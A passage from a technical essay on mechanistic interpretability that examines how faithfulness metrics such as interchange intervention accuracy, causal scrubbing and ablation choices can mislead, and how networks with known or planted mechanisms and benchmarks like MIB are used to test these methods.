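A researcher could choose such pairs in good faith. To study $a + b$, they might vary only $a$ and $b$ and hold $c$ fixed, as one would in most experiments, but here holding $c$ fixed hides the mistake.

The rival explanation, which adds $b$ and $c$ first, can also pass on selected pairs. If the base and the source always have the same $a$, swapping $h_1$ gives the base's $a$ plus the source's $b + c$, as the rival predicts. The rival passes perfectly on these pairs, even though no alignment map can make it pass on all pairs in this network.

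The full definition would catch the mistake if $c$ varies from one pair to the next. The inputs (4, 5, 7) and (6, 9, 1) both set $h_1$ to 16, but $S$ is 9 for the first and 15 for the second, so the same activation would have to represent two values of $S$. IIA doesn't check for this. Geiger and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2021 example by requiring agreement for all pairs of inputs.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) has a still smaller example, in which a network answers all four of its possible inputs correctly and the explanation has two variables. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each variable, which makes 32 swaps. Six of them fail, so the IIA is 81.25 percent. But eight of the 32 swaps copy an input's activations into a run on the same input, and these can't fail because the network answers every input correctly. Without them, the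 IIA is 75 percent.

We could avoid choosing weights by scoring the worst case, as the 2019 work on approximate abstraction does. An explanation that fails on one swap in 10,000 would then fail outright, even though its average score is 99.99 percent. This is the right standard if a single failure would be serious. But random sampling is bad at finding the worst case. With 5,000 random tests, we would miss that failure about 61 percent of the time.

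A directed search might do better, although Asiaee's results are mixed. On a small network that disagreed with the full one in about 45 percent of tests, a search that learned from earlier failures typically needed 118 tests to show that $F$ was below 0.70, while random sampling needed 88. Random sampling finds failures quickly when they are that common, so directed search should be more useful when they are rare.

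### Two inputs that are always equal

Requiring exact agreement removes the need for an average, but it still requires a set of inputs on which the network and the explanation must agree. The choice of that set alone can let a false explanation pass.

Take a system with two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that are each 0 or 1. One internal node copies $X_1$ and determines the output. Another copies $X_2$ but has no effect on the output. Suppose the two inputs are always equal, so the system only receives (0, 0) or (1, 1).

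Someone proposes an explanation with one input, an intermediate variable that copies it, and an output that copies the intermediate variable. They map the explanation's input to $X_2$ and its intermediate variable to the node that copies $X_1$. All the values match on both possible inputs, and forcing the intermediate node to 0 or 1 changes the output as predicted. The explanation therefore passes every test, even though $X_2$ has no effect on the output.

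If the system ever receives (1, 0), the explanation predicts 0 but the output is 1. Any explanation could fail on a new input in this way, because another system could behave identically on every input we tested and differently on the new one. Every causal claim therefore needs some assumption about inputs. But this explanation is already wrong about the inputs we tested. On (1, 1), the output is 1 because of $X_1$, and we can confirm this by following the wiring.

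A second objection is that the explanation should just state that it holds when $X_1 = X_2$. We often want such conditions, because a network may use a rule that works for typical inputs and fails for unusual ones. The condition makes all the predictions correct, but $X_2$ still doesn't cause the output, so trying to control the system by changing $X_2$ alone would have no effect.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposes a test for explanations of neural networks. If two features are perfectly correlated in the data, the test can't tell a detector for one from a detector for the other. The paper lists this among the method's limitations, and real data often contain features that nearly always occur together.

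The obvious remedy is to write inputs that separate the features, but this takes us outside the original input distribution. Sometimes the available data contain no suitable examples. Redwood Research mentions a hypothesis that can only be tested on texts with particular names at five or six specific positions, and the whole dataset probably contains only one such text.

### What to put in place of an activation

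Ablation tests of circuits overwrite the parts that are unimportant according to the explanation. The replacement value is part of $\Pi$. It can be zero, an average, the activation from another input, or the constant that reduces the model's performance least, which Li and Janson (2024) proposed in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*.

In a made-up network, neuron A is always 5, and a later layer uses that value directly. Neuron B is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, but the later layer uses only its square, which is always 1. The later layer therefore gets no information about the input from either neuron.

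| Replacement value | What the later layer gets from A (normally 5) | What it gets from B (normally 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 0 |
| Activation from another input | 5 | 1 |
| Least damaging constant | 5 | 1 |

Both neurons look important when their values are replaced with zeros, but only B does when they are replaced with averages. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network.

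Redwood Research argues that we should choose the replacement activation by asking what we mean when we call a component "unimportant". Usually we mean that the component carries no information about the input that matters for the task, not that the network would work without it. Taking the component's activation from another, randomly chosen input tests this most directly, because the activation stays typical but no longer depends on the current input.

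I find this argument convincing, but we still have to choose which other inputs to use. If all the prompts share a property, a resampled activation still carries that property, just as $h_1$ carried the same $c$ in every pair.

### Replacing everything the explanation allows

Causal scrubbing applies this idea to a whole explanation. It replaces each variable's activations with those from another input, chosen at random from the inputs on which the variable has the same value. It does the same for the variables that feed into this one, and so on back to the inputs. It replaces activations that are unimportant under the explanation with activations from random inputs. If the explanation is right, these replacements should not affect the model's behaviour.

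Suppose someone claims that, in the addition network, $h_2$ stores $S$ and $h_1$ stores the copy of $c$. On the input (1, 2, 3), scrubbing might take $h_2$ from (3, 0, 8), which has the same $a + b$, and $h_1$ from (7, 7, 3), which has the same $c$. The output becomes 17 instead of 6, so the explanation fails. If we had swapped only $h_2$ between inputs with the same $S$, the output would have stayed at 6 and we would have missed the error. With the correct directions, $u$ and $v$, the same replacements give 6.

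Scrubbing is stricter than single swaps in this respect, but it never makes a replacement that should change a variable's value, so it tests only which inputs count as equivalent at each place in the network. Interchange interventions make replacements that should change a variable's value and check whether the output changes as predicted.

Redwood Research tested causal scrubbing on a small model that checks whether parentheses are balanced. A partial explanation recovered 88 percent of the model's performance, and a more detailed one recovered 72 percent. The more detailed explanation makes more claims and so permits more replacements, so its lower score doesn't mean it is worse. In a second model, which continues repeated sequences, a simple explanation recovered 35 percent and a revised one recovered 86 percent.

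A few months later, one of the method's developers wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret these numbers. They could not say whether 50 percent meant that an explanation was mostly right or basically wrong. A comparison under the same conditions can help a little. Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit ranked above all 100 of its random sets. This shows that the circuits are better than chance, which is a low standard.

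### How much the replacement value matters in practice

The effect of the replacement value varies a lot between studies. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a language model learns to continue a pattern of addition examples in which every answer is one too high. The researchers replaced the outputs of the attention heads that they thought added the extra one, using zeros, averages or values chosen for each example. The model returned to ordinary addition with all three kinds of replacement. The choice of replacement value seems not to matter when an effect is this clear.

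In a harder case, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when other heads stop working. A method scores 1 for ranking the heads perfectly and 0.5 for guessing. The usual method, which removes one head at a time, scored 0.603 when the head's output was replaced with zeros and 0.753 when it was replaced with averages. The paper's own method removes heads in combination and scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four replacement values it tried. So some of the sensitivity to the replacement value may come from using the wrong test, since removing one head reveals little about a backup that is still idle.

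*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that scores varied more when the outputs of removed heads were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with averages. In one Llama model, a set of heads labelled "near-zero" often scored well when only those heads were kept and the others were set to zero. Yet removing the same heads hurt the model much less than removing the proposed circuit did. The paper suggests that a high score with zeros can reflect redundancy, or the removal of heads that were interfering.

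A result is more believable if it holds for several choices of replacement value, and checking this takes little work. But agreement between replacement values can't reveal a flaw they all share, such as coming from a dataset in which two features always vary together.

### Explanations that hold for some inputs

If an explanation works only part of the time, we can try to identify the inputs on which it works. Pîslar and colleagues point out that an explanation with an IIA of 70 percent could be mostly right or completely misleading. They combine several explanations, each with its own group of inputs. In their model of addition, the network might start by adding the first two numbers on some inputs and the last two on others. They assign any inputs that no other explanation handles well to a trivial one, which describes no intermediate steps and always passes.

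This gives two scores, faithfulness (the IIA) and strength (the share of inputs that get a non-trivial explanation). We can always raise one by lowering the other. If we assign every input to the trivial explanation, faithfulness is perfect and strength is zero. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single explanations covered at most about half the inputs with perfect faithfulness, while one combination covered 75 percent and another 88 percent.

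As a baseline for these figures, we can align a true-or-false variable with a part of the network that does nothing. For swaps between inputs on which the variable is true, the explanation correctly predicts no change, so every swap succeeds. If the variable is true half the time, this idle alignment covers 50 percent of the inputs with perfect faithfulness. A second idle alignment can cover half of the rest, bringing the total to 75 percent. The first combination's result is therefore no better than two idle alignments could achieve, but the 88 percent is stronger evidence.

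*Bucketing the Good Apples* also groups inputs by which swaps succeed, and its examples show when this is informative. In one, GPT-2 small learns to compute "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$". Aligning the final answer with a location in the seventh layer gave an IIA of about 78 percent, and grouping the inputs explained this score. Whenever "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is false, the answer equals $o_3$, so a location that holds only $o_3$ can be mistaken for one that holds the answer.

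We can check this diagnosis. If the place holds only $o_3$, a swap gives the predicted answer whenever the source's $o_3$ is true. It also does so when the base and the source agree about "$o_1$ and $o_2$". For random inputs, that makes

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.625 = 0.8125$$

or about 81 percent, close to the measured value. A score of 78 percent therefore came from an explanation that was wrong in a specific and fixable way. The researchers split the answer into two variables, repeated the procedure, and recovered the full formula.

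Scores within the groups are easier to misread. In the group where "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is true, the answer is always "true", so no swap could produce a failure. A test on Llama 3.1 8B, where the aligned variable is the language spoken in a city, has a similar problem. The overall IIA is only 14.3 percent, but it is about 98 percent among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping one English-speaking city's language for another's should change nothing, so a direction with no effect would also pass. The paper rightly treats the low overall score as a failure to find the language variable.

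In a third, more encouraging example, Gemma 2, a language model from Google, reads a list of ten statements about, for instance, who filled which cup, and answers a question about one of them. The proposed explanation is that the model finds the statement by its position in the list. This explanation holds for the first three positions and the last one, but not for those in the middle. Swaps between the four positions where it holds should change the answer, so a successful swap is evidence for the explanation. The explanation had an IIA of 90 percent on inputs picked out by a simple rule based on position, and 98 percent on inputs picked out by a classifier that used the model's internal features.

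### Who chooses the distribution

The natural reply to all these cases is that a claim can state its distribution. Asiaee recommends that researchers report $\mathcal{D}$, $\Pi$ and the score they average, and that they try several versions of $\Pi$, from mild to severe. This would be a clear improvement. "99 percent at $p = 0.1$" and "69 percent at $p = 0.5$" don't contradict each other, and a reader who sees both learns more than they would from either alone.

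A stated distribution still has to suit the reader's purpose. To judge whether a model is safe to deploy, for example, we need inputs from $\mathcal{D}$ to resemble those the model will receive in use, and we can check whether they do. However, rare inputs may matter more than their frequency suggests.

$\Pi$ has no such standard. Nobody swaps a tenth of a network's neurons in ordinary use, so no observation of the network could show that $p = 0.1$ is a better choice than $p = 0.5$. The theory of causal abstraction also doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate, as Pîslar and colleagues note.

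We could choose $\Pi$ based on how we plan to use the explanation. Someone who plans to edit a network can test the kinds of edits they plan to make. Someone who wants to rule out rival explanations can choose swaps for which the rivals predict different results, such as pairs with different $c$ in the addition network. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) defines an error score whose interventions can also target parts that have no effect according to the explanation. Targeting these parts is a good way to catch omissions, but we can only design tests against rivals and omissions we have thought of.

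Whoever proposes the explanation or builds the benchmark usually chooses the inputs and interventions. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, provides a set of paired base and source prompts for each variable, and IIA on that benchmark means accuracy on those pairs. A shared set prevents researchers from picking pairs that favour their own explanation, but any gap in the set affects everyone who uses it.

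Researchers sometimes choose a test by looking at its results. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used averages as replacement values. Copying activations from other runs had made good scores much easier to get, but the resulting circuits were "qualitatively unsatisfying". Even one part of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy than the test with averages. The choice of averages was probably sensible, but it relied on the researchers' sense of what a good circuit looks like, which is the kind of judgement that faithfulness metrics were supposed to replace.

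The author who regretted the scrubbing numbers suggests that researchers use such a score to search for explanations, then judge the explanations they find by whether they help with a further task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. Success at the task doesn't depend on the choice of $\Pi$. But it measures usefulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights shows that an explanation can be useful without being faithful.

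## Why researchers still build networks with known answers

Researchers still build networks whose mechanisms they already know. They would have no reason to if the interventional definition let them check any explanation with swaps, as anyone can check that 91 isn't prime without an answer key. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways and exposed a weakness in common checks that swaps alone had not revealed.

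Researchers still build networks with known answers partly because a definition of faithfulness doesn't test the tools used to apply it. A search method such as DAS may miss a good alignment map or return a bad one. A metric such as IIA may give a high score to an explanation that fails the definition. Explanations that we have good reason to call wrong may also satisfy the definition. A known answer can help with any of these problems, but only if we know it independently of whatever we are testing.

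### Programs compiled into weights

The most direct way to know what a network does is to write it yourself. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. One program reads a string of letters and reports, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer marks every "x" with a 1 in a reserved dimension of the residual stream. A later layer averages the marks and writes the result into another reserved dimension. The remaining 12 dimensions hold the input.

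A compiler assembles the network's weights from a written program, so we know how the network works without any interventions. We can therefore use it, without circularity, to test both search methods and metrics. A search method should find the marks in the dimension where the compiler put them, and a metric should score the written program above a wrong one.

A compiled network can also help us judge the definition. In a compiled version of the addition network, where $S = a + b$ and the output is $S + c$, one layer would hold $a$, $b$, $c$ and $S$ side by side, because Tracr reserves a separate place for each variable in every layer. The rival explanation uses a variable $T = b + c$. We can read $T$ by adding the values in the places for $b$ and $c$, and change it by adding the same amount to the values in the places for $b$ and $S$. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7), $T$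 has to rise from 5 to 12, so $b$ goes from 2 to 9 and $S$ from 3 to 10. The output is 10 + 3 = 13, as the rival explanation predicts, and the same map works for every other pair of inputs.

This map is linear and reversible, though it isn't a rotation. Whoever wrote the program knows that it never computes $b + c$. They can exclude such maps from the definition, or accept that an explanation can be correct without describing the program. The swaps give no reason to prefer either option, but knowing the program reveals the choice. Beckers and Halpern's copying example revealed the need for a choice in an earlier definition.

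Compiled networks are unusual because most of their weights are zero and their variables don't share dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a linear projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting network sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's. It seemed to store each item's target position as a single number, whereas the compiler had given every possible position its own dimension.

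They conclude that the compiler's labels are no longer an exact ground truth for such a network. The program might still be a correct explanation, because an alignment map can read either encoding. But we would have to run swaps to find out, so the known answer would depend on interventions.

### Networks trained to match an explanation

Another way to get more natural weights is to train a network until a chosen explanation fits it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced this method, called interchange intervention training. Unlike DAS, it keeps the alignment map fixed and adjusts the network's weights until swaps give the outputs the explanation predicts. If the training error is zero on all pairs of inputs, the explanation is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network.

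The small network with an IIA of 81.25 percent, mentioned earlier, shows how this works. It reports whether two inputs are both 1:

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2 \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2 \qquad \text{"true" if } h_1 + h_2 > 1$$

Under the explanation, $h_1$ stands for the first input and $h_2$ for the second. If we copy $h_1$ from (1, 0) into the run on (0, 1), the answer should be "true", but the sum is only 0.95. A single training step on a swap raises the two large weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and lowers the threshold to about 0.95. The IIA is then 100 percent. The two weights of 0.05 stay the same, so $h_1$ still carries a little of the second input, but never enough to change an answer.

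The known answer for a network like this is an explanation that passes the swap tests because researchers trained the network so that it would. The explanation's high IIA therefore can't show that IIA is a good metric.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that interchange intervention training never swaps the parts of a network that the explanation leaves out, even though these parts may still affect the output. Suppose an explanation claims that neuron $A$ computes $3x + 2$ and alone determines the output, but the network might output $A + B - C$, where $B$ and $C$ both copy $x$. Every swap of $A$ gives the predicted result because $B$ and $C$ cancel. But if we copy $B$ from the run on $x = 5$ into the run on $x = 1$, the output changes from 5 to 9.

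Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second objective, which penalises the network if swapping an unused part changes the answer. They trained 86 networks this way, one on a simplified version of the circuit for names and the rest on compiled programs. Fifty-nine of those programs came from *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024), a collection of 121 test cases. They trained the networks until they scored 100 percent on both kinds of swap.

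As a check, Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with either averages or zeros. Only the parts inside the known circuits mattered when they used averages, but other parts also mattered when they used zeros. They write that the circuits may be "not entirely true", but also that many researchers consider zeros unreliable. I think the problem is more likely the zeros, because the added objective lets an unused part contribute a constant, which zeros remove. But to choose this explanation, we have to decide which intervention to trust, and known answers were supposed to help us decide that.

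A network trained in this way can still expose a bad metric. With a flexible map, IIA could not distinguish Sutter and colleagues' "either side" network from their "middle first" network. This is a problem for IIA even if we doubt that training produced exactly the intended algorithms.

### A shared benchmark on ordinary models

*MIB* uses ordinary language models, which have no planted answer. Its causal variable track supplies an explanation and a fixed set of input pairs, and competitors look for the activations that best represent each variable. The tasks are completing sentences with names, adding two-digit numbers, answering multiple-choice questions about colours, answering school science questions, and recalling facts about cities. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 (0.5B), Gemma 2 (2B) and Llama 3.1 (8B), though not every model does every task. The benchmark leaves out examples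 that a model answers incorrectly.

The pairs can separate variables that are easy to confuse. For multiple-choice questions, the explanation is that the model finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. When a pair differs in both position and letters, swapping in the source's position should make the model output the base's letter at that position, while swapping in the source's answer should make it output the source's letter.

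The table shows the IIA in Llama 3.1 for three of the variables, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The last two rows are later submissions.

| Method | Answer's position | Carrying the one | City's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap all activations at one place | 46% (68%) | 35% (45%) | 47% (53%) |
| Select neurons | 66% (73%) | 47% (58%) | 53% (59%) |
| Select principal components | 53% (74%) | 37% (56%) | 48% (54%) |
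| Select sparse autoencoder features | 58% (65%) | 38% (55%) | 50% (57%) |
| DAS | 77% (91%) | 54% (65%) | 58% (64%) |
| DAS with a simple non-linear step | not tested | 53% (65%) | 70% (79%) |
| DAS with a small neural network | 81% (94%) | not tested | 70% (78%) |

DAS usually beats the other original methods, as expected, because only DAS learns its directions from the explanation, using an objective close to the score itself. The comparison between neurons and sparse autoencoders is more informative. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many rarely active features, which researchers hope correspond to meaningful concepts. Both methods used the explanation to choose which units to swap, but the autoencoder's features did no better than plain neurons.

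The ranking shows which methods find activations that pass the test, but not whether the explanations are right. In the city task, about half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so a method whose swaps did nothing would score around 50 percent. DAS's average of 58 percent for the country is barely better. *PLOT* lists MIB among the earlier work that mixed pairs where the swap should change the answer with pairs where it should not.

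The low scores for carrying could mean that the models have no variable for it or that they store the variable non-linearly. *MIB* predicts that "submissions that beat baselines will require genuine progress", but Sutter and colleagues found a parasite feature for carrying in the same Llama model, which is a reason to doubt this prediction. A submission could get a better score by finding something the model doesn't use.

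*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the two later submissions in the table, both from one team. Both add a non-linear step to DAS during training. They improved the scores for cities a lot, but the team tried only one of them on carrying, where it just matched DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that the non-linear step may have learned the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls. A planted answer would be one such control, but these models don't have one.

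*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) supports this caution. It ran a new method through MIB's official evaluator and reported the method's accuracy at each layer. On multiple-choice questions, the best place to intervene moved from the answer's letter in early layers to the last word in later ones. On the city task, accuracy stayed close to that of a random subspace in every layer. MIB's usual summary, an average and a maximum, would not have shown either pattern.

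*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) re-examines CausalGym, an earlier benchmark of 29 language tasks that measures how strongly a swap shifts the odds between two answers. At every model size, DAS typically scored 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as swapping the whole state, even though the whole state contains everything the source run stored at that place. The paper attributes the excess to DAS's training objective, which rewards larger effects. MIB is less exposed to this problem because a swap that gives the predicted answer counts once, however strongly it shifts the odds.

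MIB's circuit track allows circuits to score higher than the full model. One of its two measures gives higher scores to circuits that favour the right answer more strongly, and a circuit that behaved exactly like the full model at every size would score 1. *Matryoshka attribution* (September 2026) reported first place on the leaderboard with an average of 5.6, so the winning circuits must favour the right answer far more strongly than the models they come from. The other measure is the distance between a circuit's behaviour and the model's, which suits researchers who want circuits that behave like the model.

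### Networks with nothing to find

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a cheaper kind of known answer, a network that hasn't learned the mechanism in question. An explanation becomes a statistical conclusion, which has to beat what the same method finds in such a network. Researchers first run the method on the trained network and record its score, $T_{\text{obs}}$. They then randomise the weights $B$ times, run the whole method again on each version, and count how often a randomised network does at least as well:

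$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks with a score} \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

A small $p$ means the trained network's score would be surprising if there were nothing to find. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05.

The paper applied this test to probes. In BERT, probes on every layer predicted much better than chance whether film reviews were positive. But no layer's probe did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed.

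The choice of randomised network determines what the test can show. In another experiment, probes predicted the location of places from Pythia-160m's activations. The model's word representations already explained about 45 percent of the variation before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Because the randomised versions kept the original word representations, the comparison isolated what the layers add. If researchers had compared the model with guessing instead, they would have credited the layers with information that was already in the word representations.

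IIA fits into the same framework, but researchers usually report it without a measure of uncertainty or a comparison with randomised networks. The test would have flagged the perfect alignments for the name task in Pythia models with random weights. If every randomised network scores 100 percent, no trained network can score higher, so $p$ is 1.

The test covers the search method and the metric together, and doesn't use interventions to establish that the random network has learned nothing. But it only protects against finding an explanation in a network that has learned nothing. A trained network may contain usable information that a random one lacks, and a wrong explanation can rely on it, so the parasite feature for carrying might well pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls this kind of correction a low bar. The test also can't check the definition of faithfulness,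 because comparison with a random network doesn't show which of two explanations of a trained one is right.

### Whether the results carry over to ordinary networks

Lindner and colleagues treat success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Gupta and colleagues make the stronger claim that a method that fails on their networks will also fail on the best language models. This seems plausible because their networks are small and each runs only one algorithm, but the way the networks are built can also create difficulties. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores on both kinds of swap. Some of the methods they tested rely on gradients. Lindner and colleagues also note that a method might depend on features that real models have and compiled ones lack.

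*MIB* provides evidence of such a mismatch. It includes one network with a planted circuit for the name task. The first column of scores shows how well each method separates the circuit's connections from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is expected from guessing. The other columns show how far the resulting circuits' behaviour is from the full model's on the same task, where 0 is best.

| Method for scoring connections | Planted circuit | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 |
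|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Swap each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | not tested |
| Estimate the effect of a swap | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Estimate the effect of inserting an average | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Swapping each connection separately did worse than random scores on the planted circuit but gave the best result in GPT-2. It ran on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain some of the difference. The two estimates also swap ranks between the networks. The planted network may be too unlike GPT-2, or a circuit may be able to match GPT-2's behaviour closely without being its real mechanism. We would need to know GPT-2's real mechanism to tell which explanation is right.

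Gupta and colleagues have some evidence that their networks are realistic. The networks' weights are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks, and when researchers remove the parts that ACDC rejects, the networks respond more like ordinary ones than compiled networks do. On their benchmark, ACDC clearly beat a method called subnetwork probing, whereas the two had looked about equally good on circuits that people had found by hand.

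However, the benchmark assigns variables to whole attention heads and MLP layers, so it doesn't test whether DAS finds the right directions inside a layer. This is an important gap for the interventional definition. Gupta and colleagues leave it to future work to build networks with variables planted in such directions.

A metric's failures on networks with planted pathways carry over to ordinary networks more easily than its success rates do. If a distance check can miss the pathways Liu and Chen planted, it can miss similar ones in ordinary networks, but we can't learn from the planted networks how common such pathways are.
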